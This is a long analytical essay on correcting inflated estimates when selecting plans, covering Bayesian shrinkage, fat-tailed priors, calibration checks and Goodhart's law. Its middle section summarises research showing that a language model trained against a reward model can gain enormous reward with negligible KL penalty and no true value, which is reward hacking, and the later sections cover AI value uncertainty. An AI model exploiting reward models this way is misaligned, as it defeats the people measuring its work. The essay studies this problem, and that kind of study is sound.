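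Whether the tails are thin or fat affects which ideas a company should launch. Azevedo and colleagues calculate that, with a fat-tailed prior, an idea's estimate must be 2.39 standard errors above zero if launching costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth, and 3.61 if it costs five times as much. With the matched normal prior, the thresholds would be about 1.2 and 5.7, so the company would launch too many mediocre ideas when the cost is low and reject outstanding ones when it is high. Shrinking with the wrong shape of prior can even be worse than not shrinking. When Mudd and colleagues simulated experiments with very fat-tailed true effects, a normal prior did worse than the raw estimates.

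The mixture of an ordinary and an exceptional class described earlier can replace a Student-t as a fat-tailed prior, because the two behave similarly over the range that matters. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (Pananos, 2026) explains that a Student-t is a mixture of infinitely many normal distributions, and gets much the same curve from four. Pananos was looking for an alternative to the default prior at the software company Datadog, a normal distribution with an SD of 5%. Under that prior, a true effect would exceed 20% in either direction about once in 16,000 experiments, but Pananos sees effects of that size more often.

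### Selecting plans when the error has the fat tail

With a fat-tailed error, choosing higher and higher scores can end up achieving nothing. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this for the average true value of all plans whose estimate is at least t. As t rises, the average returns to m, the mean of plans that nobody selected. The name refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof has three conditions:

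1. True value and error are independent, and true value has a finite mean.
2. The error is subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them is responsible for nearly all of it.
3. The tail of true value is sufficiently thinner than that of the error. For some p > 1, tᵖ × P(μ > t) / P(e > t) must go to zero as t grows.

When errors have a fat tail, very large errors of similar size are almost equally likely. An error of 10,000 is almost as likely as one of 9,900, so a plan worth 100 has hardly any advantage over a worthless one in reaching a score of 10,000. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that stricter selection raises the average true value of the selected plans without limit if the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, the error is independent of true value, and true values have no upper limit.

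They found a similar problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model to score well with a reward model and usually penalise it for departing from its original behaviour. The penalty is a quantity called KL divergence. To raise the average score by c, the model only has to give a share c/t of its answers scores above t. The penalty for this is at most about

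(c/t) × log(1 / P(score > t))

If the tail of the scores is fatter than exponential, the penalty goes to zero as t grows. A model can therefore have an enormous average score with almost no penalty and no more true value than before. The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for fat tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal, as did one reward model's scores for random text. The other model's scores for 30,000 random texts were ambiguous. A search for texts with extreme scores found only modest scores. These results suggest that the two models, which are now old, have thin-tailed errors, but the evidence is indirect because nobody knew the texts' true values.

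A different penalty may help with training. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalizes making rare outputs common. It proves that this limits how far the average score can rise for a class of fat tails that doesn't include power laws. Its bound on the highest of n scores grows as (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for a normal tail and smaller for fatter ones. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles log n, which raises the bound by a factor of 1.4 with a normal tail and by a factor of 4 if θ is one half.

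El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied cases where both true value and error have power-law tails. If true value has the fatter tail, the estimate becomes an excellent guide among the top plans. If the error has the fatter tail, the correlation between estimate and true value among the top plans eventually turns negative. How strict selection must be before it does this harm depends on the case. In one example, where the error SD was only 1/256 of the SD of true values, the correlation turned negative only when selecting about one plan in four million. When true values had an upper limit, this could begin at around one in 256.

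### When the error depends on the plan

Independence is the weakest of these conditions. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems to fail in practice, and give an example in which thin tails offer no protection. Put in the units used here, true values are normal with an SD of 100. Errors are normal with an SD of 200 for plans worth between −100 and 100, and zero for all others. The error averages zero at every true value. But nearly all very high scores come from the plans with errors, so the average true value of the selected plans approaches 100 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as zero, which is a slip, but the point stands.)

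El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a worse case, in which the error averages zero and has the same SD for every plan but has a fatter tail for worse plans. As selection gets stricter, the average true value of the selected plans falls without limit. An analyst could measure σ perfectly at every level of true value and still not detect the problem.

A thinner error tail isn't always safer. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses an example in which large errors occur mostly on plans with low true values. The error's density falls as a power b of its size, so a higher b means a thinner tail. Doubling a high selection threshold divides the average true value of the selected plans by 4 if b is 3, and by 8 if b is 4.

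They also consider the case where true value and error are both normal but correlated. The weight then follows the earlier formula for a prior and a score that share a mistake, with the sign of the correlation reversed. A strong enough negative correlation between true value and error makes the weight zero or even negative. This could happen if the plans an evaluator overrates most are the harmful ones, for example because their downsides are hidden. Before relying on any tail shape, an analyst should ask which plans the evaluator is likely to get badly wrong.

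### Breakthrough or misjudgement

There are good reasons to expect the true values of AI plans to have fat tails. Azevedo and colleagues cite signs of fat tails at Facebook and eBay as well as Bing. In the automated AI research described earlier, the average idea did harm while a few produced large gains. A plan's value is also often the product of several factors, such as the number of people it reaches, the benefit to each person, and how long the benefit lasts. When several factors vary, their product has a fatter upper tail than the factors themselves.

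However, multiplying factors also fattens the tail of the error. An evaluator who overestimates each of five factors by a factor of two overestimates the product 32-fold. The true value also usually has a ceiling. A job-placement programme can't place more people than are looking for work, but a mistake about units can produce a score of any size. An analyst who knows the ceiling can cut off the upper tail of the prior without any outcome data.

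Search makes misjudgements more likely to matter, because it tends to find plans on which the evaluator has little data. For such plans, superficial signs of quality dominate the score, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In a small simulation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang drew 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm and scored each with a measure that was right about everything except how quickly users become hooked on what they have seen. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true performance, yet the version with the highest score, 61,099, had a true performance of 986. The best version had a true performance of 56,539.

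If extreme true values and extreme errors both occur, the corrected value depends mainly on which are more common. The table uses the earlier estimate of 600, with an ordinary SD of 100 for both the true value and the error.

| Breakthrough plans | Gross misjudgements | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | 566 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 520 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 80 |
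| None | 1 in 100 | 34 |

For a novel plan whose only support is a high score from a language model, the lower rows seem more plausible than the upper ones. Evaluators make gross mistakes for mundane reasons, such as a sign error or a faulty program, whereas a breakthrough has to work in practice. This judgement could be wrong for a field where AI systems have already produced several breakthroughs.

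Checking an extreme estimate is also useful. If breakthroughs and misjudgements are equally common, and a plan passes an independent check that removes nine in ten misjudgements, its corrected value rises from 300 to 520.

### Why data seldom settle which tail is fatter

The estimates alone can't show whether the true values have thin or fat tails, however many estimates there are. In the opening example, the estimates have exactly the same distribution whether 1% of plans are breakthroughs or 1% of evaluations are misjudgements, because each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, and the two cases only swap their distributions. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study of Bing, makes the general point that when the shape of the error is unknown, recovering the distribution of true effects requires further data or assumptions. Normal errors were a reasonable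 assumption there because the samples were huge, but we can't assume them for a model that scores a plan by reading it.

Even at Bing, the evidence for a fat tail comes from few experiments. Across the 1,466 experiments that Azevedo and colleagues analyzed, the measured effects on the share of successful searches had an SD of 0.063%, but the largest was 1.525%. That one experiment accounts for about 40% of the variance, so the width of a matched normal prior depends heavily on whether it is in the sample. Azevedo and colleagues warn that faults in running an experiment can produce a few large false effects, which an analyst could mistake for a fat tail of true ones. They therefore excluded from this sample any experiment that showed signs of trouble.

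How fat the tails should be also depends on which outcome counts as true value. For four measures of users' short-term experience, the fitted degrees of freedom were between 0.8 and 1.3, so the tails were extremely fat. For two measures of long-term engagement, which Bing's engineers consider more important, they were about 4, which means thinner tails. The same ideas can look like rare, large successes on one measure and fairly ordinary on another, although effects on the long-term measures were also harder to detect.

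Records of plans and outcomes are much smaller than Bing's. If one evaluation in a hundred is a gross misjudgement, a record of forty plans has about a two in three chance of containing none. It takes about 300 plans to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and about 3,000 if the rate is one in a thousand. A record without gross misjudgements is therefore weak evidence that the evaluator's errors have thin tails.

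A handful of outcomes from the highest-scoring plans would be better evidence of whether extreme scores come from breakthroughs or misjudgements than hundreds from plans with middling scores. Plans that score 600 will mostly turn out to be worth nearly that much if breakthroughs are the only source of extreme scores, and close to nothing if misjudgements are. But only about one plan in 360 scores 600 or more in the opening example, and people may be least willing to try a novel plan with an extreme score.

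## What a wrong prior does to the correction

An analyst will rarely get both the mean and the width of a prior right. Suppose m and α are the prior mean and weight that fit the plans' true values and the evaluator's actual errors, but the analyst uses m′ and α′ instead. For a plan with estimate V, the analyst reports m′ + α′(V − m′). Plans with that estimate are really worth m + α(V − m) on average. Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms gives the error that remains after the correction:

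remaining error = (1 − α′)(m′ − m) + (α′ − α)(V − m)

If only the mean is wrong, α′ equals α and the error is (1 − α)(m′ − m). This error doesn't depend on the estimate V, so it is the same for the best of 10,000 candidates as for a plan nobody selected. It is largest where shrinkage is strongest. In the running example, a prior mean that is 50 too high adds 40 to the corrected value of the novel plan, which has a weight of 0.2, but only 10 to that of the familiar plan, which has a weight of 0.8.

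If only the width is wrong and both means are zero, the error is (α′ − α)V. This error is proportional to the estimate, and the highest estimate in a pool rises as the pool gets bigger. For example, if τ is 1 and σ is 2, the right weight is 0.2, but an analyst who takes τ to be 2 uses 0.5.

| Candidates searched | Winner's estimate, on average | Reported value | True value | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
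| 10 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.6 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

Searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the winner's true value by 0.6 but its reported value by 1.5. The wrong prior is still much better than none. With 100 candidates, the raw estimate is 4.5 too high, and the faulty correction removes more than 60% of that error.

### Too wide or too narrow

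Underestimating τ does less harm than overestimating it in this example. With τ at 0.5, the analyst would report the winner of 100 candidates at 0.3 instead of 1.1, an error of 0.8, compared with 1.7 for doubling τ. Underestimating τ does more harm when the right weight is high. If τ were 2 and σ were 1, halving τ would lower the weight from 0.8 to 0.5, while doubling it would raise the weight only to 0.94. For a novel plan with a poor evaluator, then, a prior that is too wide usually distorts the reported value more than one that is too narrow.

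For small mistakes, differentiating α with respect to τ gives a handy rule:

change in α ≈ 2α(1 − α) × proportional error in τ

Setting τ 10% too high raises a weight of 0.2 by about 0.03, so the novel plan's estimate of 600 shrinks to 139 instead of 120. At a weight of 0.98, the same mistake would hardly change the estimate. An error in σ has the same effect with the opposite sign.

A pessimistic m can offset a τ that is too large for only one estimate at a time. If the right prior for the novel plan has mean 0 and SD 100 but the analyst uses an SD of 200, a prior mean of −360 would give the right answer for an estimate of 600, but an estimate of 300 would need a mean of −180.

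### When the choice changes as well

If all the candidates share one prior and one σ, the corrected value rises with the estimate whatever m′ and τ′ the analyst uses. A wrong prior therefore doesn't change the ranking, so the analyst picks the same plan as with the correct prior but expects too much or too little from it.

The decision to go ahead at all can still be wrong. With m at −50, τ at 100 and σ at 200, a plan beats doing nothing on average only if its estimate is above 200. An analyst who takes τ to be 200 would accept any plan with an estimate above 50, including those between 50 and 200, which do harm on average.

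When σ differs between plans, a wrong prior can also reverse the ranking. The familiar plan in the running example has a corrected value of 200. With τ at 100, the novel plan's estimate of 600 shrinks to 120, and the analyst rejects it. But if the true values of novel plans have an SD of 300, the right weight is 0.69 and the novel plan is worth about 415. The analyst loses an average of 215 by choosing the familiar plan.

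A wrong τ changes the choice only if the assumed and true values fall on opposite sides of 141, the point where the two plans are equally good. Someone who assumed 130 when the truth was 50 would overvalue the novel plan fivefold, at 178 instead of 35, but would still make the right choice. A wrong prior mean can also reverse the ranking, because it affects the novel plan more. If the analyst sets the mean for both plans more than 133 too high, the novel plan wrongly ranks first.

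### Denrell and Liu on top performers

The opposite mistake is to choose a plan whose high score mostly shows that the evaluator is unreliable about it. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains a 2012 model of the general problem by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu. In the model, performance depends on merit and on a mechanism that amplifies early luck, such as word of mouth. If people differ less in merit than in how strongly this mechanism works for them, the very top performers are mainly those whose luck it amplified most, and the second best have the highest expected merit.

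Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a Top 20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single. Acts that had reached between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted next result.

The same thing can happen to plans if the evaluator's error SD varies and the analyst doesn't know which plans the evaluator judges badly. Suppose the plans' true values have mean 0 and SD 100, and the evaluator's error SD is 50 for half of the plans and 500 for the rest. An analyst who ignores the difference and enters the combined error SD of 355 gives every plan a weight of 0.07.

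| Estimate | Chance that σ is 50 for this plan | Reported value, single weight | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 7 | 62 |
| 200 | 50% | 15 | 84 |
| 300 | 13% | 22 | 41 |
| 400 | 1% | 29 | 18 |
| 600 | almost zero | 44 | 23 |

With any single weight, the plan with an estimate of 600 ranks first, but a plan with an estimate of 200 is worth more than three times as much. The prior is right here, and the only mistake is in σ. Even a rough judgement about which plans the evaluator understands would help, because the analyst could then use two weights instead of one.

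### Discounting twice

A correction can also be too strong because it is applied twice. A careful forecaster who gets a raw figure of 600 for the novel plan might shrink it to 120 before reporting it. If the analyst mistakes 120 for a raw estimate and applies the weight of 0.2 again, the plan's estimated value falls to 24. With m at zero, two discounts multiply the raw figure by α² instead of α, which for this plan is equivalent to assuming a τ of 41 when it is really 100.

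The second discount also distorts comparisons, because it cuts the novel plan's corrected value by 80% but the familiar plan's by only 20%, from 200 to 160. A bias against novel plans can therefore arise even if everyone applies the same reasonable prior.

If the prompt tells a language model to allow for over-optimism, the model may lower its scores by an unknown amount, and the analyst can't tell how much correction is left to make. It is safer to ask for an estimate without that allowance and to keep the prompt fixed while measuring σ. If that isn't possible, the analyst can regress outcomes on the scores as they are, because the fitted slope will reflect any discount the model has already applied.

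An analyst may also correct twice, by shrinking the winner's estimate and then subtracting the average overstatement of winners. In the example with τ at 1 and σ at 2, the winner of 100 candidates has an average estimate of 5.6, which correctly shrinks to 1.1. Subtracting the average overstatement of 4.5 as well gives −3.4, which would make the best-scoring plan look much worse than doing nothing.

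Lowering m and raising σ for a novel plan is not double discounting when the reasons differ. The lower m reflects how often such plans fail, and the higher σ reflects how poorly the evaluator predicts which ones will fail. An extra "novelty penalty" on the result would need a reason that neither number already covers.

### Shared error that survives shrinkage

Suppose every estimate also contains the same error b. The right corrected value is then m + α(V − b − m), and the remaining error becomes

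(1 − α′)(m′ − m) + (α′ − α)(V − b − m) + α′b

An error of αb remains even with the right mean and weight. Searching more candidates does not change it, because b is the same for all of them.

Shrinking harder, by lowering the weight, can't replace subtracting a suspected shared error. The table compares the correct answers with those from halving the weight, where m is 0, b is 300 and the correct weight is 0.2.

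| Estimate | Right value, after subtracting 300 | Value with a weight of 0.1 and no subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 30 |
| 600 | 60 | 60 |
| 900 | 120 | 90 |

The lower weight happens to be right for an estimate of 600, but it overvalues worthless plans and undervalues the best ones. An analyst who believes that the evaluator overrates every plan should therefore estimate by how much and subtract that amount before shrinking.

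### Dawid's selection paradox

All these errors are more serious because Bayesian inference makes no extra deduction from the winner's estimate for having won, a feature Philip Dawid drew attention to in 1994. Classical statistics requires an allowance for the selection.

The conflict is sharpest when the prior is nearly flat, because the winner's estimate then gets almost no correction. Dawid saw nothing illogical in this but thought the standard priors were the problem. According to the abstract, which Senn reproduces, such priors usually have "an unreasonable determinism property" when there are many unknown quantities.

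An analyst who assumes that 10,000 plans have independent, normally distributed true values with mean 0 and SD 100 is also assuming, before seeing any estimates, that the best plan is worth about 385, give or take 30. Few people who choose an SD of 100 would claim to know the best plan's value that precisely.

Dawid's warning that selection inflates the influence of the prior also follows from the formula for a wrong width. If τ is 1 and σ is 2 but the analyst assumes τ is 2, the remaining error for a randomly chosen plan averages zero, with an SD of 0.67. For the winner of 10,000 candidates, the same mistake leaves an average error of 2.6, because the analyst looks only at the top estimate.

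### Replies to the paradox

*Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (Kristensen and Parner, 2025) reviews the replies. Senn, and later Micha Mandel and Yosef Rinott, concluded that the apparent immunity to selection comes from assuming that the true values are independent under the prior. Without that assumption, the other estimates in a batch provide information about the winner's true value.

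Suppose the prior variance splits into a part between batches, τ_B², and a part between plans within a batch, τ_W². With n plans whose estimates average V̄, the normal model gives

batch mean B = m + [τ_B² / (τ_B² + (τ_W² + σ²)/n)] × (V̄ − m)

corrected value = B + [τ_W² / (τ_W² + σ²)] × (V − B)

Suppose the novel plan with an estimate of 600 is in a batch of forty, and its prior variance of 10,000 is split equally between the two parts. The plan's corrected value is 67 if the forty estimates average 0 and 212 if they average 200. The simple formula gives 120 in both cases, so wrongly assuming independence can distort the correction as much as getting τ wrong.

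The fact that a plan won matters only when the analyst sees just the top score, because knowing that 39 related plans scored lower is then useful evidence. Senn simulated this case with half of the prior variance common to each group of ten treatments. The line relating true values to observed ones differed between winners and randomly chosen treatments, whereas it had been the same for both when the treatments were independent.

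A single batch isn't enough to determine how the variance divides between τ_B² and τ_W², so the division has to come from the prior. Each added level also needs its own prior. Senn (2012) observes in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities* that handling these higher levels honestly is harder than many people suppose.

By contrast, David Harville argued in 2022, according to Kristensen and Parner's summary, that the analyst should condition the posterior on the selection having taken place, which can also be described as using a different prior. The dispute is then largely about which population of plans the prior should describe.

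Kristensen and Parner make a similar point about trials that can stop early. Investigator A always collects two rounds of data. Investigator B stops after the first if its average exceeds a threshold. If both end up with the same two rounds of data, they should draw the same conclusion on the usual Bayesian account, even though B might have stopped early. Kristensen and Parner show that this result depends on treating the threshold as unrelated to the effect under study. If the prior relates the two, the posterior mean gains a correction that closely resembles the classical one.

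An AI search that runs until some plan scores above 600 raises the same issue. If the team picked 600 arbitrarily, the stopping rule needs no adjustment beyond the prior. But if the team picked it because pilot work suggested that good plans in this field score about 600, the threshold carries information about the plans that the prior should include.

### A method that lets the estimate widen the prior

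Mudd and colleagues designed their variant of shrinkage, called Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage, to cope with wrong priors. The analyst starts with a general τ from past experiments but gives each experiment its own prior variance, which grows with the size of its estimate. With a prior mean of zero, that variance is

(V² + τ²) / 4

which replaces τ² in the usual weight. An extreme estimate therefore widens its own prior and keeps most of its value. For an evaluator with σ at 200 and a general τ of 100, the method gives these values:

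| Estimate | Hybrid shrinkage | Right value if τ really is 100 | Right value if τ is really 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 20 | 69 |
| 200 | 48 | 40 | 138 |
| 600 | 419 | 120 | 415 |
| 1,000 | 863 | 200 | 692 |

The hybrid method would have accepted the novel plan that was wrongly rejected under the narrow prior. But it would have estimated that plan's value at 419 even if the narrow prior had been right.

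Writing out the deduction shows why. The method lowers a positive estimate by

4σ²V / (V² + τ² + 4σ²)

which peaks when V² equals τ² + 4σ² and is always less than σ. The winner of 100 candidates in the example with σ at 2 was overrated by 4.5, more than twice what this method could ever subtract. It suits settings where σ is known and fairly small compared with real differences between plans. A novel plan scored by a language model usually fails on both counts.

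Mudd and colleagues tested the method in simulations with three kinds of faulty prior, keeping only experiments whose estimates passed a significance threshold. In one, the prior was normal but the true effects had fat tails. In another, the analysis assumed a mean of zero when the true mean was higher. Ordinary shrinkage did best when the true mean was close to zero, but it got steadily worse as the mean rose because it pulled the estimates for good experiments too far down. Hybrid shrinkage beat the raw estimates at every true mean they tried, and it did much better than ordinary shrinkage when the assumed mean was badly wrong.

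The remaining simulation involved hidden selection. An experiment had to do well on two measures, such as clicks and revenue, but the analysis used only one. When the true effects on the two measures were closely correlated, doing well on the other measure was evidence of a larger effect. The analysis ignored that evidence, so ordinary shrinkage reduced the estimates too much. Hybrid shrinkage had less bias but higher squared error, which shows that reducing bias doesn't always make a corrected estimate more accurate. The hybrid intervals were also wider than they needed to be.

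Meta's 167 repeated experiments, where hybrid shrinkage had the smallest average error, also tested the intervals. In a shorter 2025 version of the paper, Mudd and colleagues report that intervals meant to contain 90% of results contained 91% with either form of shrinkage and 92% with the raw estimates. The errors in these experiments were well measured, so the results are little evidence of how the intervals would perform for an evaluator who has to guess σ.

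### A bandit study with only small losses

Wrong priors look fairly harmless in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (Li, Rafferty and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines bandit experiments, which send more participants to the options that have done best so far. In the paper's design, a share ε of participants get an option at random. The rest get each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.

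The experimenter chooses ε before the experiment starts, using a prior for the options' average outcomes. Li and colleagues chose ε using a prior with mean 0.35 and SD 0.15, then simulated experiments in which the real mean was different. They scored each design by its average outcome minus a penalty for the number of participants it needed to reach a reliable conclusion.

When the real mean was between 0.30 and 0.50, the loss from the wrong prior was at most 0.002 compared with the best ε. The loss rose to 0.024 at a mean of 0.25 and 0.047 at 0.20. Choosing ε at random would have led to a loss of between 0.017 and 0.083, so even the worst of these priors was better than no prior. Mistakes in the prior's SD also did little harm unless they were large. The loss was greatest when the real SD was 0.09 instead of 0.15.

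These losses are small because the experimenter's prior is used only to set ε. The rule that assigns participants starts from a flat or nearly uninformative prior and updates on their actual outcomes, so the experimenter's mistaken prior never enters the estimate of any option. But when someone commits to a novel plan after a single evaluation, the prior directly affects the chosen plan's estimated value, and no outcomes arrive in time to correct it.

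### Why further outcomes reduce the damage

Kristensen and Parner note that the influence of a prior fades as data accumulate. For example, suppose τ is 100 but the analyst takes it to be 200, and each estimate has an independent error with an SD of 200. The initial estimate for the novel plan is 600, so the plan is worth 120 on average, and further estimates will also average 120. The analyst averages all the estimates and shrinks the result.

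| Independent estimates | Their average | Reported value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 300 | 120 |
| 4 | 240 | 192 | 120 |
| 16 | 150 | 141 | 120 |
| 100 | 125 | 124 | 120 |

Three more estimates remove 60% of the remaining error, mainly because they dilute the lucky estimate that got the plan chosen. With 100 estimates, the wrong prior hardly matters.

This protection depends on the errors being new each time. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated 50 firms whose performance was the sum of skill and luck. Each round, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%, and half of all new firms had high skill. When each firm kept the same luck throughout, and luck had a fat tail, the share of highly skilled firms rose for a while and then fell back towards one half. Only firms with enormous luck survived that many rounds, and skill made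 little difference to whether a firm had it. When every firm drew new luck each round from the same fat-tailed distribution, the share of highly skilled firms kept rising.

If the evaluator makes the same mistake about a plan every time, an AI search that repeatedly discards the lowest-scoring plans is like the firms with fixed luck. Scoring a plan again with the same evaluator would then give no protection. Even a small trial of the plan would do more to correct a wrong prior, provided the trial measures the outcome in question and its errors are unrelated to the evaluator's.

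## Testing a prior and deciding when several remain

The proof that shrinkage removes the optimizer's curse averages over the analyst's own prior, so it holds for any prior, including a wrong one. An analyst who sets τ too high therefore expects no disappointment on average but will still overvalue high-scoring plans, even if they apply Bayes' rule correctly.

### Bayes' rule and calibration

AI alignment researcher Abram Demski raised this problem in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) while withdrawing an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning prevents predictable disappointment. Demski asks for calibration as a separate requirement, meaning that nobody should be able to improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. Bayes' rule guarantees calibration only if the prior is correct.

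Observing outcomes doesn't necessarily correct a wrong prior. In the simple normal model, the analyst has fixed m and τ and treats plans as independent, so even a thousand earlier outcomes don't change the next plan's corrected value. The analyst can instead assign probabilities to a list of possible values of τ and update them as outcomes arrive. This works if the right value is on the list, a condition called realizability. If τ is really 100 but the list contains only 150, 200 and 300, the probability will concentrate on 150, and the novel plan's corrected value will settle at 216 instead of 120.

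Demski also doubts that a broad list is enough. Stuart Armstrong had argued that an AI can escape Goodhart's law by properly representing its uncertainty about what people value. Suppose such an AI assigns a 40% probability to the right account of human values and 60% to a wrong one. A plan worth −100 on the right account and +100 on the wrong one has an expected value of +20, so the AI carries it out. Demski concludes that, in the worst case, the right account needs a probability above one half to be sure of any influence.

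Armstrong replied that the truth must be among the hypotheses, but that a designer can ensure this by defining human values as the result of a set process and starting from a very large set of possibilities. The AI also needn't foresee every future problem, as long as it would recognise each one when it arose. The figure of one half assumes that losses stay in proportion. If the plan destroys something essential, so that it is worth −1,000 on the right account, its expected value is −340 and the AI rejects it. Demski agreed that such information helps but was unsure that it solves the problem completely. Armstrong's follow-up, *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), argues that people fear over-optimised results because they know something important that the model leaves out. An analyst who has that fear about a high-scoring plan should try to identify the missing knowledge and put it into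 the prior.

A team at the AI Safety Camp research programme later worked through examples of both positions. Its *AISC team report* (2023) concludes that Bayesian reasoning beats Goodhart's law when the beliefs are right, but that wrong beliefs bring the problem back one level up, because the corrected estimate is itself an imperfect measure that someone is maximising.

The normal model shows roughly how large this second curse can be. Suppose an analyst sets a separate prior mean for each of 100 novel plans, with τ at 100 and σ at 200. The right mean is zero for every plan, but the analyst's means have errors with an SD of 50. The highest corrected value will be about 150, but that plan's true value will be about 84. With the right prior means, the winner's corrected and true values would both have been 112. The team suspects that adding a layer of probabilities over priors wouldn't help,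 since the original prior should already contain everything the analyst knows.

### Plotting the surprises

An analyst can check whether the corrected estimates are calibrated. Before anyone carries out a plan, the analyst records the raw estimate, the prior, σ, the corrected estimate, the number of candidates and how to measure the outcome. The surprise is the outcome minus the corrected estimate. If the corrected estimates are calibrated, the average surprise is zero at every level of the estimate.

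The analyst should plot each surprise against the corrected estimate and look for a pattern, because overvalued and undervalued plans can cancel out in the overall average.

| Pattern of surprises | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| Level, around zero | None within the range tested |
| Level, below zero | Prior mean too high, or an error shared by all the estimates |
| Falling as the corrected estimate rises | Weight on the estimate too high |
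| Rising as the corrected estimate rises | Weight on the estimate too low |
| Level, then a sharp drop among the highest estimates | Gross misjudgements, or a search that exploited the evaluator |

If the analyst uses a weight of α′ when the right weight is α, the line through the surprises has a slope of α/α′ − 1. For example, the slope is −0.6 if the analyst uses 0.5 when the right weight is 0.2, and +1.5 if the analyst uses 0.2 when the right weight is 0.5.

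The surprises should also be about as large as the model predicts. Dividing each one by the SD that remains under the model (89 for the novel plan) should give numbers with an SD of about 1. With twenty plans, this figure will usually fall between 0.7 and 1.3 if the model is right. A figure of 2 would mean that the analyst is far too confident, even if the corrected estimates are right on average.

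An analyst can check a prior before any outcomes are known by comparing the estimates with the spread it implies. With τ at 100 and σ at 200, estimates should have an SD of 224. The highest of forty estimates then has a 14% chance of exceeding 600, so an estimate of that size is compatible with the prior. The chance that it exceeds 1,000 is less than one in 5,000. An analyst who sees an estimate of 1,000 shouldn't simply shrink it to 200, because it is strong evidence that τ, σ or the shape of a distribution is wrong.

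### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the right weight is 0.2 or 0.5. The natural test is to carry out some plans and fit a line to their true values against their estimates. If the estimates have an SD of s, the true values scatter around the line with an SD of s√(α(1 − α)). With n plans from a random sample, the standard error of the slope is therefore about

√(α(1 − α) / n)

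The standard error after n outcomes is 0.4/√n if α is 0.2 and 0.5/√n if α is 0.5. The chance of a wrong verdict is 5% in either case when the gap of 0.3 is 1.645 times the sum of the two standard errors, which takes about 25 outcomes in this design. The figures below assume that the estimates have an SD of 224.

| Plans carried out | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| Half with estimates near 0, half near 600 | 14 |
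| Random sample of the pool | 25 |
| Only the winners of separate pools of forty | about 110 |
| Random sample, but each outcome has a measurement error with an SD of 200 | about 120 |

Winners are uninformative about the slope because their estimates are all high and fairly similar. Even with a random sample, telling a slope of 0.2 from one of 0.3 takes about 200 outcomes.

An analyst who trusts the prior mean and is sure there is no shared error can do much better. Plans with an estimate of 600 are worth 120 on average if the weight is 0.2 and 300 if it is 0.5, and about four outcomes are enough to tell these apart. But a weight of 0.5 with a shared error of 360 also predicts 120. Four disappointing winners would show that the correction is too weak for plans like them, but not how to correct a plan with an estimate of 200.

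Some plans that did not rank first are therefore worth carrying out when failure would do little harm. Among 100 novel plans with a weight of 0.2, the top scorer is worth about 112 on average and a random pick from the top ten about 77, so each random pick gives up about 35 on average. Demski favours a similar rule, quantilization, for a different reason. Choosing at random from the highest-rated options limits how strongly selection favours plans the evaluator has mistakenly overrated.

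Demski points out that even a calibrated record corrects only errors that recur, so extreme values that rarely come up remain a concern.

### Corrections that need little or no prior

The simplest alternative to a prior is to choose a plan using one evaluation and estimate its value using another. If the errors in the second evaluation average zero and are independent of those in the first, the second estimate is right on average for the chosen plan, because it wasn't used to make the choice.

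That stops being true once the analyst also uses the second estimate to decide whether to go ahead. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the overvaluation that arises whenever someone accepts an option because its estimate passes a threshold, even with no competing options. Suppose an analyst has the novel plan scored again, with a fresh error of SD 200, and will go ahead only if the new score is above 200. When the new score passes, it averages 349 but the plan is worth 158, so the analyst still has to shrink the score.

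Bootstrap correction estimates the overstatement from the data. The analyst draws many new samples from the original data, with replacement, and picks a winner in each. The winner's average in the new sample tends to exceed the same option's average in the original data, and the analyst subtracts the typical excess from the real winner's estimate. This requires many separate observations on each option. A single score from a language model cannot be usefully resampled, and resampling ten scores of one plan measures only the noise between readings.

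*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (Iyengar, Lam and Wang, 2023) replaces the resampling with a formula that extends Akaike's information criterion, a standard tool for comparing statistical models, to comparing decisions. In a portfolio problem with 40 assets and 100 observations, the plain average overestimated how well the portfolios performed, and five-fold cross-validation underestimated it. The formula was accurate enough to identify the best setting. It requires solving the optimisation problem only once, whereas leaving out each observation in turn means solving it 100 more times. But the user must know the mathematical form of the objective and have data from the conditions in which the decision will apply, which rules out most novel plans.

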